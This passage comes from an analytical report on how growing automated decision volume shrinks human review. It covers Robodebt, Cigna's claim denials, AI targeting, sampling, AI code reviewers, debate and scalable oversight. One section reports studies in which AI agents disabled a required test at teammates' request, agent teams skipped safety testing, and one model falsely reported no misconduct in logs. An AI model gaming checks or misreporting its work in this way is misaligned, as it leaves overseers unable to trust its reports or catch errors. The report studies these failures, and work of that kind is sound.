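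Because volume is fixed, AI also frees people to do other checking. Vejborg estimates that one diagnostic examination of a recalled woman takes as long as 30 to 50 readings. The 38,977 readings the Danish programme saved would therefore free enough time for about 800 to 1,300 such examinations. Lauritzen told RSNA, a radiologists' society, that AI gives radiologists more time for high-risk cases. But a small rise in recalls can use up some of the time saved. If MASAI's interim difference in recalls of 0.2 percentage points is real, the extra examinations would take up roughly a tenth of the time saved on readings, by Vejborg's estimate.

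Saturated demand makes this kind of transfer possible but doesn't ensure it. A hospital has good reason to keep its breast radiologists, who are scarce and have other patients waiting, while a call-centre operator with a savings target has less reason to keep its agents. Revelio Labs finds that only 10.8% of the workers who move on from call centres get better-paid jobs in technical support, customer success, or software and data.

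The evidence so far doesn't show that human review is cut less where volume is fixed. Danish radiologists did a third fewer readings per woman. At the software company that tripled its output, the share of changes that a human reviewed fell by about a quarter, although the share with written human comments fell by almost half. These measures aren't equivalent, and the Danish programme had tested its AI on 114,421 earlier examinations before relying on it. Still, screening is evidence against the idea that saturated demand protects human review.

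Total review hours help distinguish cost pressure from volume pressure. Cost pressure should reduce the total, as happened in Denmark, while volume pressure should keep it level or raise it, even as each decision gets less review. The software company's staff, for example, did more reviews in total. But Denmark isn't a pure case of cost pressure. Its programme is meant to screen women every two years, but the gaps were 845 and 993 days, so it was running late. A staff shortage can limit how much work gets done even if demand never grows.

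Changes to the age limits for screening could provide a fairer test. Eisemann and colleagues note that guidelines now also recommend mammography for women in their forties and early seventies. If some regions widen their invitations earlier than others while using the same AI and a similar number of radiologists, researchers could compare the AI score below which each region uses a single reader. If volume pressure matters, regions with more women to screen should raise that limit further, whereas under cost pressure alone the limits should be similar everywhere. The same comparison in customer service would require companies to publish how many contacts they receive and what share of AI answers a person checks.

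## Benefit, insurance and military decisions: volume set by the operator

An agency chooses how many debt notices to send, an insurer how many claims to refuse, and an army how many targets to list. Nobody wants to be the subject of these decisions, and the people affected bear much of the harm when one is wrong. A cancer screening programme also sets its own volume, by choosing whom to invite, but the women it invites generally want their cancers found, and they can decline.

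These decisions can still multiply when they cost less to make. Suppose a welfare agency has 100,000 suspected overpayments, and the amounts it expects to recover are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000. If an officer's investigation costs $900, only 10,000 cases are worth pursuing. If software cuts the cost to $50, that number rises to 95,000. This is Bessen's model with the agency's gains in place of the buyers' values. Here ε must mean the percentage rise in the number of decisions an operator makes when its own cost per decision falls by 1%.

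That number doesn't measure what the public wants, and it leaves out the time and money that a person loses because of a decision. It can also change suddenly. A minister who needs budget savings can order more investigations even if each one costs the same as before, and a legal limit can stop them even if they cost nothing.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government tried to recover welfare overpayments through a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The scheme used simple automation, not AI, and its main calculation was a division.

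Welfare recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and the Department of Human Services compared these reports with annual figures from the tax office. Before Robodebt, a discrepancy only prompted an investigation. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints long extracts from the official inquiry report, a compliance officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Robodebt handed most of this work to the recipient.

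| | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 20,000 reviews a year | 20,000 notices a week from September 2016 |
| Who looked into a discrepancy | A compliance officer | The recipient, online |
| Evidence for a debt | Details from the recipient or employer | Tax office figure, averaged, unless the recipient supplied something better |

Averaging spread a person's earnings evenly over the period their employer had reported, which was often the whole year. A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earn nothing and claim benefits for the other half. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Under an invented rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the student would receive a false debt of A$5,850.

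Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so that they would get help when their income was low. An expert who reported to the inquiry explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady earnings are an especially poor assumption for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The government planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, or about 289,000 for each year. This was 14 times as many as officers had been checking. At 20,000 notices a week, this first batch would have lasted about 43 weeks, but the government extended the scheme to five more financial years. An operator can add to its own work this way without anyone requesting it.

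Removing officers was essential to the plan. The government expected the first batch to save A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 per case, and the inquiry found that these savings depended on conducting most cases online with as little staff involvement as possible. The compliance division's telephone number was deliberately left out of letters to recipients. Officers' review was a large part of the cost in Robodebt, so cutting it made the volume possible, whereas at the software company review became scarce after drafting became easy.

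The new cases were also likely to be worth less than the old ones. Officers had already chosen the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, and the inquiry thought these had probably yielded most of the money. A careful operator would have expected lower returns from the remaining files, but the government seems to have treated hundreds of thousands of discrepancies as debts.

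Recipients were poorly placed to do the officers' job. Some had to document earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging, a total of 99,404 people.

### What the errors cost

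*Accountability and justice* estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them faced demands to repay almost A$752 million, or nearly A$2,000 each. When the inquiry reported, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave higher figures of 526,000 people and A$1.76 billion, according to the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

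Two mothers told the inquiry that their sons had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them, and the inquiry knew of another death that appeared to have resulted from one of the letters.

The scheme also lost the government money. The same transcript quotes the inquiry's estimate that the scheme cost A$971 million to run, suspend and wind back, and saved A$406 million, for a net loss of A$565 million. The government had planned to save A$4.7 billion, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. These figures exclude the wider cost to recipients and the economy, which the inquiry did not try to measure.

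### Bulk denials at Cigna

American health insurers also make decisions that the people affected would rather avoid. In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the largest insurers, handles some of these rejections through a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The system checks each test or treatment against a list of the illnesses for which Cigna will cover it.

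In a 2023 investigation of PxDx with The Capitol Forum, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors signed off on denials of mismatched claims in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records, they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 70 doctors over those two months.

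Former executives said that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna therefore found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to review them. In 2014, for example, it was paying every claim for a certain test of the nervous system without looking at the file. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce over 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. That saving would not cover a review costing several hundred dollars, but it is worthwhile if a doctor can approve 50 denials in ten seconds, as one former Cigna doctor described.

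For these claims, PxDx technically increased human review, from none to about a second, but that matters less than the change in who bears the cost of mistakes. Mistakes cost Cigna or the employers whose plans it ran when it paid claims without checking them, but could cost patients when it denied claims with little checking. Average review per decision can therefore be misleading unless it is reported separately for decisions that help the person affected and decisions that hurt them.

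Cigna disputes much of this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't give another. It argues that PxDx speeds up payment for claims that meet its policies, and that doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* quotes the company as saying that the reviews happen after treatment, that PxDx doesn't use AI, and that most patients pay nothing extra even when a claim is denied.

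Cigna's position is more reasonable if most of the medical judgement goes into writing the coverage policy. If a test is useless for a particular diagnosis, a doctor may learn little by reading thousands of files with the same mismatch. The policy would then resemble the shared checks in Catalini and colleagues' model, where an organisation pays once for something that improves many decisions.

But a sound general policy can still be wrong for a particular patient. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because there was no earlier record of the deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer ruled that it had been necessary. Neither this case nor the speed of the reviews can establish how often PxDx was wrong.

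### Targets in war

Armies have also used AI to produce far more targets than before. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's military, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that an AI system had produced 100 a day during the 2021 war.

Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine's *Lavender* about a different system, which rated how likely people were to belong to an armed group. They said it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said a manual check of a sample had found the system wrong about 10% of the time, and that commanders pressed them for more targets.

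The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The 20-second figure comes from the testimony of anonymous officers, not from a measurement, and may not describe how others worked. Both sides agree that a person approved the targets but disagree about how much checking that involved.

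Reviewers may also work quickly with American systems. An Army targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, the Pentagon's AI-assisted targeting system, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, the time per target falls from two minutes to 45 seconds. Maven may do enough of the preparation to make the shorter check just as good, but we can't tell from the approval rate alone.

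### When an error counts as a gain

In a market, customers who receive bad work can complain, demand a refund or buy elsewhere, so errors eventually reduce the seller's income. Robodebt's errors initially increased the scheme's apparent savings, because a false debt counted towards the savings target just as a real one did, and brought in the same money if the recipient paid. Having officers check cases would have added to the scheme's costs and removed some of those apparent savings.

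In the earlier formula for the best review time, K is the organisation's loss from an error that gets through. If the organisation gains from the error, K is negative and its best review time is zero, however cheap reviewers are. An ample supply of reviewers protected review in the market example, but it would not help here unless the operator had a reason to want its errors found.

Appeals can give an insurer a financial reason to avoid wrongful denials, if enough patients file them. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose a wrongful denial saves an insurer $135, every wrongly refused patient who appeals wins, and each appeal costs the insurer $300 to handle. With 5% appealing, a wrongful denial still leaves the insurer about $113 better off on average. It would lose money only if more than 31% appealed. This incentive doesn't show that Cigna wanted to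 deny valid claims. Employers who buy its plans could also move to another insurer if enough of their staff complained.

Armies are a less clear case. Striking the wrong person wastes weapons and can damage the war effort, so K is usually positive for the army as a whole. But an officer under pressure to deliver more targets may get credit for wrong targets as well as right ones, much as the programmers with an output target got credit for every merged change.

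### What brought review back

Publicity had the fastest effect on Robodebt, but the effect didn't last. In December 2016, within months of the full launch, the press published many stories about false debts, and in January 2017 the department paused the system to make improvements. That April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that the system was operating within the law, and the department resumed using it.

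An outside reviewer is of limited use if the operator controls what the reviewer sees, and the Ombudsman did not have all the relevant information. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing that proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission did not refer either official to prosecutors because it lacked enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

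Legal action ended the practice. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging broke the law. In November the government announced it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, almost three years after the first wave of bad publicity. A class action settled in 2020, and the government cancelled or refunded the debts and paid A$112 million in interest. This made K in the formula positive, but only after the harm had occurred.

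The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, and that agencies explain how their systems work and publish the rules so that experts can examine them. It also suggested a body to audit such systems. These measures would make errors easier to find, but they don't require an officer to check every decision.

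Publicity about Cigna in March 2023 drew concern from state insurance commissioners and federal lawmakers, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, and patients soon sued. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed their claim for benefits but let three of the six plaintiffs pursue two other claims, alleging that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests and broke California's unfair competition law. One of those three has since left the case, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (August 12, 2026).

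Later that month, the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) recorded that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The trial was set for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. More than three years after the ProPublica report, no trial has decided whether the reviews were adequate.

The California plaintiffs still have to persuade the judge to let them represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied through PxDx. Few people would sue alone over a $350 test, but a high volume of denials can make the combined losses large enough to justify a lawsuit. The plaintiffs argue that one process treated everyone alike, without individual review. Cigna replies that the cases differ too much to try together, because each test had its own coverage policy, some patients appealed and some never had to pay a bill.

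## Machine checks and checking by sample

The dispute over PxDx is partly about whether Cigna can check a rule once instead of checking each patient's claim. Reviewing an individual decision can correct it for the person it affects, while reviewing the process shows how often it goes wrong and whether to keep using it. As volume grows, an organisation can keep reviewing the process with very little human time, but reviewing individual decisions is much harder to sustain.

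### What a sample can show

Suppose a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors. If 1% of all decisions were wrong, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the reviewer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If n checks find no errors, the rate is below roughly 3/n with the same confidence. The total number of decisions doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the sample, so the reviewer learns as much about the error rate whether the 300 checks cover 3% of 10,000 decisions or 0.03% of a million.

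Checking a sample leaves most errors uncorrected. If 1% of decisions are wrong, 10,000 decisions contain 100 errors and a million contain 10,000, but checking a sample of 300 would uncover about three in either case.

A careful sample can reveal problems that hurried review of every case misses. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, examined debt cases in Los Angeles that creditors had won because the debtor never responded. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each request for such a judgment, checking over a dozen requirements. The researchers had law students recheck 188 of these cases, with three students per case and about 14 minutes per reading. Of the 188, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment. At that rate, the court's 30,000 requests a year would lead to about 1,200 wrong judgments, though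 with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 8%. The audit doesn't identify which of the cases outside the sample are wrong.

The 3/n rule assumes that reviewers recognise every error in the sample. If they notice only half of the errors, finding none in 300 checks puts the error rate below 2%, not 1%.

Rare errors are hard to find by sampling. If one decision in 100,000 is disastrous, a sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including one, and showing that the rate is lower than that would take about 300,000 checks with no such error. Sampling can also miss clustered errors. If software wrongly refuses every claim from people with a disease that accounts for 0.2% of claims, a sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing none of those claims. Reviewers can deliberately check more cases from such a group and weight the results afterwards, but only if they already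 suspect a problem there.

The same problem affects tests of an automated checker. In an example in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 20 of 1,000 items are defective, so an ordinary sample of 100 contains about two defects. If the sample has two, each one the checker misses lowers its measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

Error rates can also change, for instance after a model update. If reviewers check 300 decisions a week and investigate when they find five or more errors, they have about a 72% chance of noticing in the first week that the error rate has jumped from 0.5% to 2%. By the end of that week, the system has made about 200 errors if it handles 10,000 decisions a week, and about 20,000 if it handles a million. To notice after the same number of errors at the higher volume, the organisation would have to check the same share of decisions, so review hours would grow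 with volume.

### Proofs and tests

Machine checks can cover every output. Formal proof is the strongest kind, because a proof checker confirms that a program meets its specification for every possible input. In Gan's formula, proofs raise the machine-checkable share m towards 1, at which point coverage no longer depends on reviewer hours.

The specification can still leave something out. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the items come out in order, a program that returns an empty list will pass. People have time to read a specification very carefully when it covers a million outputs, but if each output needs its own, they have a million to read.

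Tests are weaker than proofs because they try only selected inputs. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, pairs real programming problems with tests that people have screened for fairness. A later project, SWE-ABS, produced stronger tests for the same problems. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that these stronger tests rejected 18.6% of 14,446 AI-written patches that had passed the original tests. Some of the rejected patches may be fine, because the stronger tests are based on the official fix and can require details that the original problem never mentioned.

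### How much AI reviewers catch

An AI reviewer can look for faults that no test covers. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that had passed the original tests. According to the researchers' corrected labels, 55 patches were wrong and 35 were correct. The models could read the code and run their own tests, and an effort setting controlled how much work they did.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review |
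|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low effort | 67% | 6% | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high effort | 45% | 6% | 12 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, high effort | 49% | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, low effort | 78% | 6% | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high effort | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

Machine review varies in depth as well as coverage, and an organisation can reduce the depth by changing a setting. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 of the 90 patches without recording any reasoning. AI reviewers covered 84% of changes at the software company that tried to double its output, but that figure is of little use without a count of the faults they caught.

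Even the best setting in the table let through almost half of the wrong patches. If a sixth of incoming patches are wrong, Opus at high effort raises the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%. But once the number of incoming patches has grown 2.2-fold, as many wrong ones get through as before anyone used the reviewer. The reviewer may perform better than these figures suggest, because an AI model later judged that the failing test went beyond the stated problem for 32 of the 55 wrong patches. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses AI reviewers as a gate, so the unfavorable result runs against their commercial interest.

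*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 old pull requests that had each introduced a known defect. The best reviewers found about a third of the defects, and nearly half of the most severe ones. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the defects, even though 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by the quality of its comments would greatly overestimate how well it protects against defects.

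Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should help people rather than decide what to merge. But all these defects had made it into the original projects, so any human review at the time had missed them. Finding a third of such defects adds meaningfully to human review. The models in the study were also older than the Claude 5.5 models that Shen and colleagues tested.

### Whether people act on the comments

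Estimates of how often programmers follow an AI reviewer's advice vary widely. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, classified 71% of 53,086 AI comments as useful, mostly because a person had marked the discussion as resolved. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that projects adopted only 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of suggestions by people. The second measure is stricter because a programmer can mark a comment as resolved just to clear it. The 71% is probably an upper limit on how often the advice changed the code.

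Programmers replied to only about 7% of the comments they left unresolved. When they gave a reason, it was most often that the AI was wrong or that the code was deliberately written that way. Cynthia and colleagues also found that programmers were more likely to act on comments that included a ready-made code change and less likely to act on long or complex ones.

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* that 45% of pull requests with comments only from AI reviewers were merged, compared with 68% of those with comments only from people. They attribute part of the gap to noisy AI comments. A simpler explanation is that people ignore pull requests they don't want, which leaves only comments from AI.

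### Helping people judge work they could not check alone

Some work is too long or too difficult for a person to check unaided. Alignment researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Dario Amodei and colleagues described the problem in 2016, and in 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or weaker model picks the winner. The hope is that confirming a flaw someone has pointed out is easier than finding it.

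Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people judging claims about unfamiliar science and technology. By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single AI adviser, which argued for the true answer in some sessions and the false one in others, made no significant difference. With several judges' votes weighted and combined, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are clear improvements, but guessing would give 50%, so a single judge who has read a debate is still a poor safeguard.

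Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's seemed to fall from 85% to 79%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation, based on code and logic problems. An AI critic helped a weaker AI judge in three of five pairings, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. One critique brought nearly all the benefit, so a long debate may be unnecessary.

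The strongest result for reducing human review comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking. An AI model rated 1,918 AI-written sentences for accuracy, and people rated only the 280 it was least confident about.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People only, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI only | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the uncertain 15% | 89.3% |
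| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The share of sentences that people checked fell from 100% to 15% while accuracy rose by more than ten points, so in this case oversight improved with less human review per decision. The figures also imply that about three quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences that nobody checked because the AI was confident about them. An organisation that sends only doubtful cases to people therefore also needs to have a sample of the confident ones checked.

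People who saw the AI's evidence did better, but those who also saw its reasoning and verdict tended to follow it when it was wrong. Worledge and colleagues used a similar approach in their court study, where an AI assistant gave recommendations with quotations from the case files. Law students who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those who worked alone. At that speed, the same staff could handle about 35% more cases. Worledge and colleagues note that debt buyers may use AI to file many more cases.

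Good design can't be taken for granted. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone.

In theory, human effort could grow much more slowly than the amount of AI work. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes formal protocols in which an algorithm does most of the verification and needs only a few human judgments to catch a wrong claim. If a person does the checking instead, the guarantee depends on that person's error rate.

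### Models that make the same mistakes

The figure cited earlier, that when two models are both wrong they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. Kim, Garg and colleagues also found in that paper that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when different companies built them. An AI judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself, especially ones from the same company.

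Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this weakens a panel of AI judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much statistical information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula, the three were worth about 1.4 judges. Even a hundred judges with that correlation would be worth only 1.8.

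Adding weaker models to the panel of three strong ones made it more independent but lowered the accuracy of its majority vote from 93.3% to 91.5%. Different kinds of AI judges can also make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of a decision model's confident errors.

Running code or checking a proof gives more independent evidence, because the result doesn't depend on a model's opinion. But if one model writes both the program and its tests, a misunderstanding of the task can end up in both.

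### Teams of agents that check less

Adding more AI agents can reduce checking even when each one behaves well alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to balance catching nearly every case against keeping costs down, because they could not fully achieve both. The researchers compared one agent with a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

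Software built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two Opus models and small for two less capable models. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished system on real data and to fix harmful results they found. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the differences in testing and fixing explained the results less well.

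Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. The study covers only Claude models, but it suggests that making one agent responsible for safety works better than adding reviewers.

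AI reviewers can also yield to pressure from other agents. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 agreed to disable a required test in 22% of runs when one AI teammate asked, and in 43 to 48% when four or more others backed the request. When checking sixteen teammates' logs for misconduct, a model called Argon wrongly reported that there was none in 6% of runs, while two other models checked every log every time.

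### When oversight can keep up with volume

This hypothetical comparison of three ways to use human time assumes that 1% of decisions are wrong, and that a person takes six minutes to check a decision and never misses an error. The AI reviewer flags 55% of wrong decisions and 6% of correct ones, which are roughly the rates for Opus at high effort.

| What people check | Hours for 10,000 decisions | Hours for 100,000 decisions | Errors that nobody checks |
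|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 in both cases |
| What the AI reviewer flags | 65 | 650 | 45, then 450 |
| A random sample of 300 | 30 | 30 | 97, then 997 |

Checking by sample is the only method that keeps human hours constant as volume grows, but it leaves nearly all the errors in place. The AI reviewer cuts human review time by 94%, but the remaining hours still grow with volume. More than nine in ten of its flags are false alarms, so people could learn to dismiss them.

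If volume grows tenfold, the number of missed errors stays level only if each draft contains a tenth as many errors or the machine check misses a tenth as large a share of them. Proofs and thorough tests can come close to this where people can specify exactly what they want, but the AI reviewers described here are still far from it. False alarms also have to become rarer, or handling them will use up the human reviewers' time. The check must also be able to stop a bad output, because a warning has no effect if nobody reads it.

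An organisation can learn whether its machine checks meet these conditions only by comparing them with trusted human judgments. Hossain and colleagues suggest that about 100 such judgments can reveal which checks make the same mistakes, though rare failures need more. The organisation has to repeat the comparison when the model or the type of work changes. People also have to write the specifications, decide which errors are tolerable, and review each decision that could cause irreversible harm.

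All of this depends on people who can still judge the work without help. In the DeepMind study, individual raters' unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one, after the pool had gained practice. By then the AI's evidence no longer improved their ratings of the difficult sentences, and seeing its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made those ratings worse. An organisation that relies on such people therefore has a reason to keep giving them some cases to check unaided, even when the AI is faster.

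## Liability, legal duties and limits on intake

Growing volume means more mistakes unless the error rate falls. People who tolerate occasional mistakes may object when mistakes become common. This could create demand for stricter checks, which would work against the hypothesis.

### Airline crashes and traffic growth

Commercial aviation faced this problem in the 1990s. The accident rate per flight had barely improved in two decades, while traffic kept growing. In 1997 a White House commission led by Vice President Al Gore cited a Boeing projection that, unless the rate fell, an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015. The commission called for the fatal accident rate to be cut by 80% within ten years. If traffic doubled in that time, the cut would still reduce fatal accidents by 60%.

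The American government and the aviation industry then set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studied past accidents to find their most common causes. One was pilots unknowingly flying a working aircraft into the ground. Regulators later required equipment that compares an airliner's position with a map of the terrain and warns the pilots. By the team's own estimate, the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, though newer aircraft probably account for some of that. Worldwide passenger numbers more than doubled, but the weekly crashes did not happen.

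So growth in volume can make an industry safer. But remedies like the terrain warning prevented errors without adding an inspector to every flight. An AI company under similar pressure might improve its models and automated checks while human review per decision kept falling.

AI mistakes may also cause less alarm than plane crashes, which kill many people at once and lead to public investigations. Road crashes cause much less alarm, though they kill around 40,000 Americans a year, because they mostly kill one or two people at a time. Wrongly refused claims and false debts are more like road crashes. The Australian government kept using income averaging for almost three years after the first wave of bad publicity about Robodebt. People may also overlook growing harm if an organisation publishes only its error rate, which can fall even as the total number of errors rises.

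### Making organisations pay for errors

Liability makes errors more expensive for an organisation, so it should lead to longer reviews. In the earlier example with elastic demand and a fixed supply of reviewer hours, review time fell from 8 minutes to 2. To bring it back to 8, each error would have to cost the organisation about $1,450 instead of $556. Reviewer time would then cost $390 an hour, the price of a decision would return to $125, and volume would fall back to its level before AI. When the supply of reviewer hours is fixed, liability can keep reviews long only by preventing volume from growing.

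That penalty is 2.6 times the actual harm, and courts usually award only compensation. A directive that the European Union adopted in 2024 moves towards strict liability for software makers. It treats software as a product, so someone injured by a defect can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as those from a wrongly refused loan. It also applies mainly to makers, whereas the organisation using the software often decides whether to shorten reviews.

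Lawyers are a useful test because they are personally responsible for what they file. In American federal courts, a lawyer's signature certifies that the claims in a filing have support. Yet Hiroki Naito notes in *Flow-by-Flow* that courts have issued a growing number of decisions about invented authorities since *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer filed a brief citing cases that a chatbot had made up. In a later Georgia case, neither the lawyer who filed the invented cases nor the trial court caught them, and the court relied on them in an order that an appeals court later vacated.

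An invented case is one of the easiest AI errors to catch, since anyone can look it up and the opposing side has a strong incentive to do so. Liability may do even less to prevent errors that are harder to spot. However, these court decisions don't show how many lawyers now check their citations because they fear a penalty.

Insurers can also insist on human review, as malpractice insurers often do in radiology, but the signature they require doesn't show how careful the review was.

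### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems. These include many of the systems used to choose staff, judge borrowers, and grant or reclaim public benefits. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

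Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or, with one exception, a minimum share of decisions that a person must check. Oversight must be in proportion to the risk, so what counts as enough will depend on regulators, courts and technical standards. The exception is software that identifies people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

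The high-risk rules don't apply yet. Most were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to receive the standards that will turn the legal duties into working procedures.

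Much of the work described in earlier sections would fall outside these rules. Ordinary code review isn't on the high-risk list, and the Act doesn't cover military systems. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Robodebt would probably have fallen outside the Act too, because the Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

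### When a required reviewer doesn't really review

Critics of these laws argue that requiring a human doesn't ensure that the human checks anything. Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022 and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, so the policies can make faulty systems seem acceptable. Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system without real control over it.

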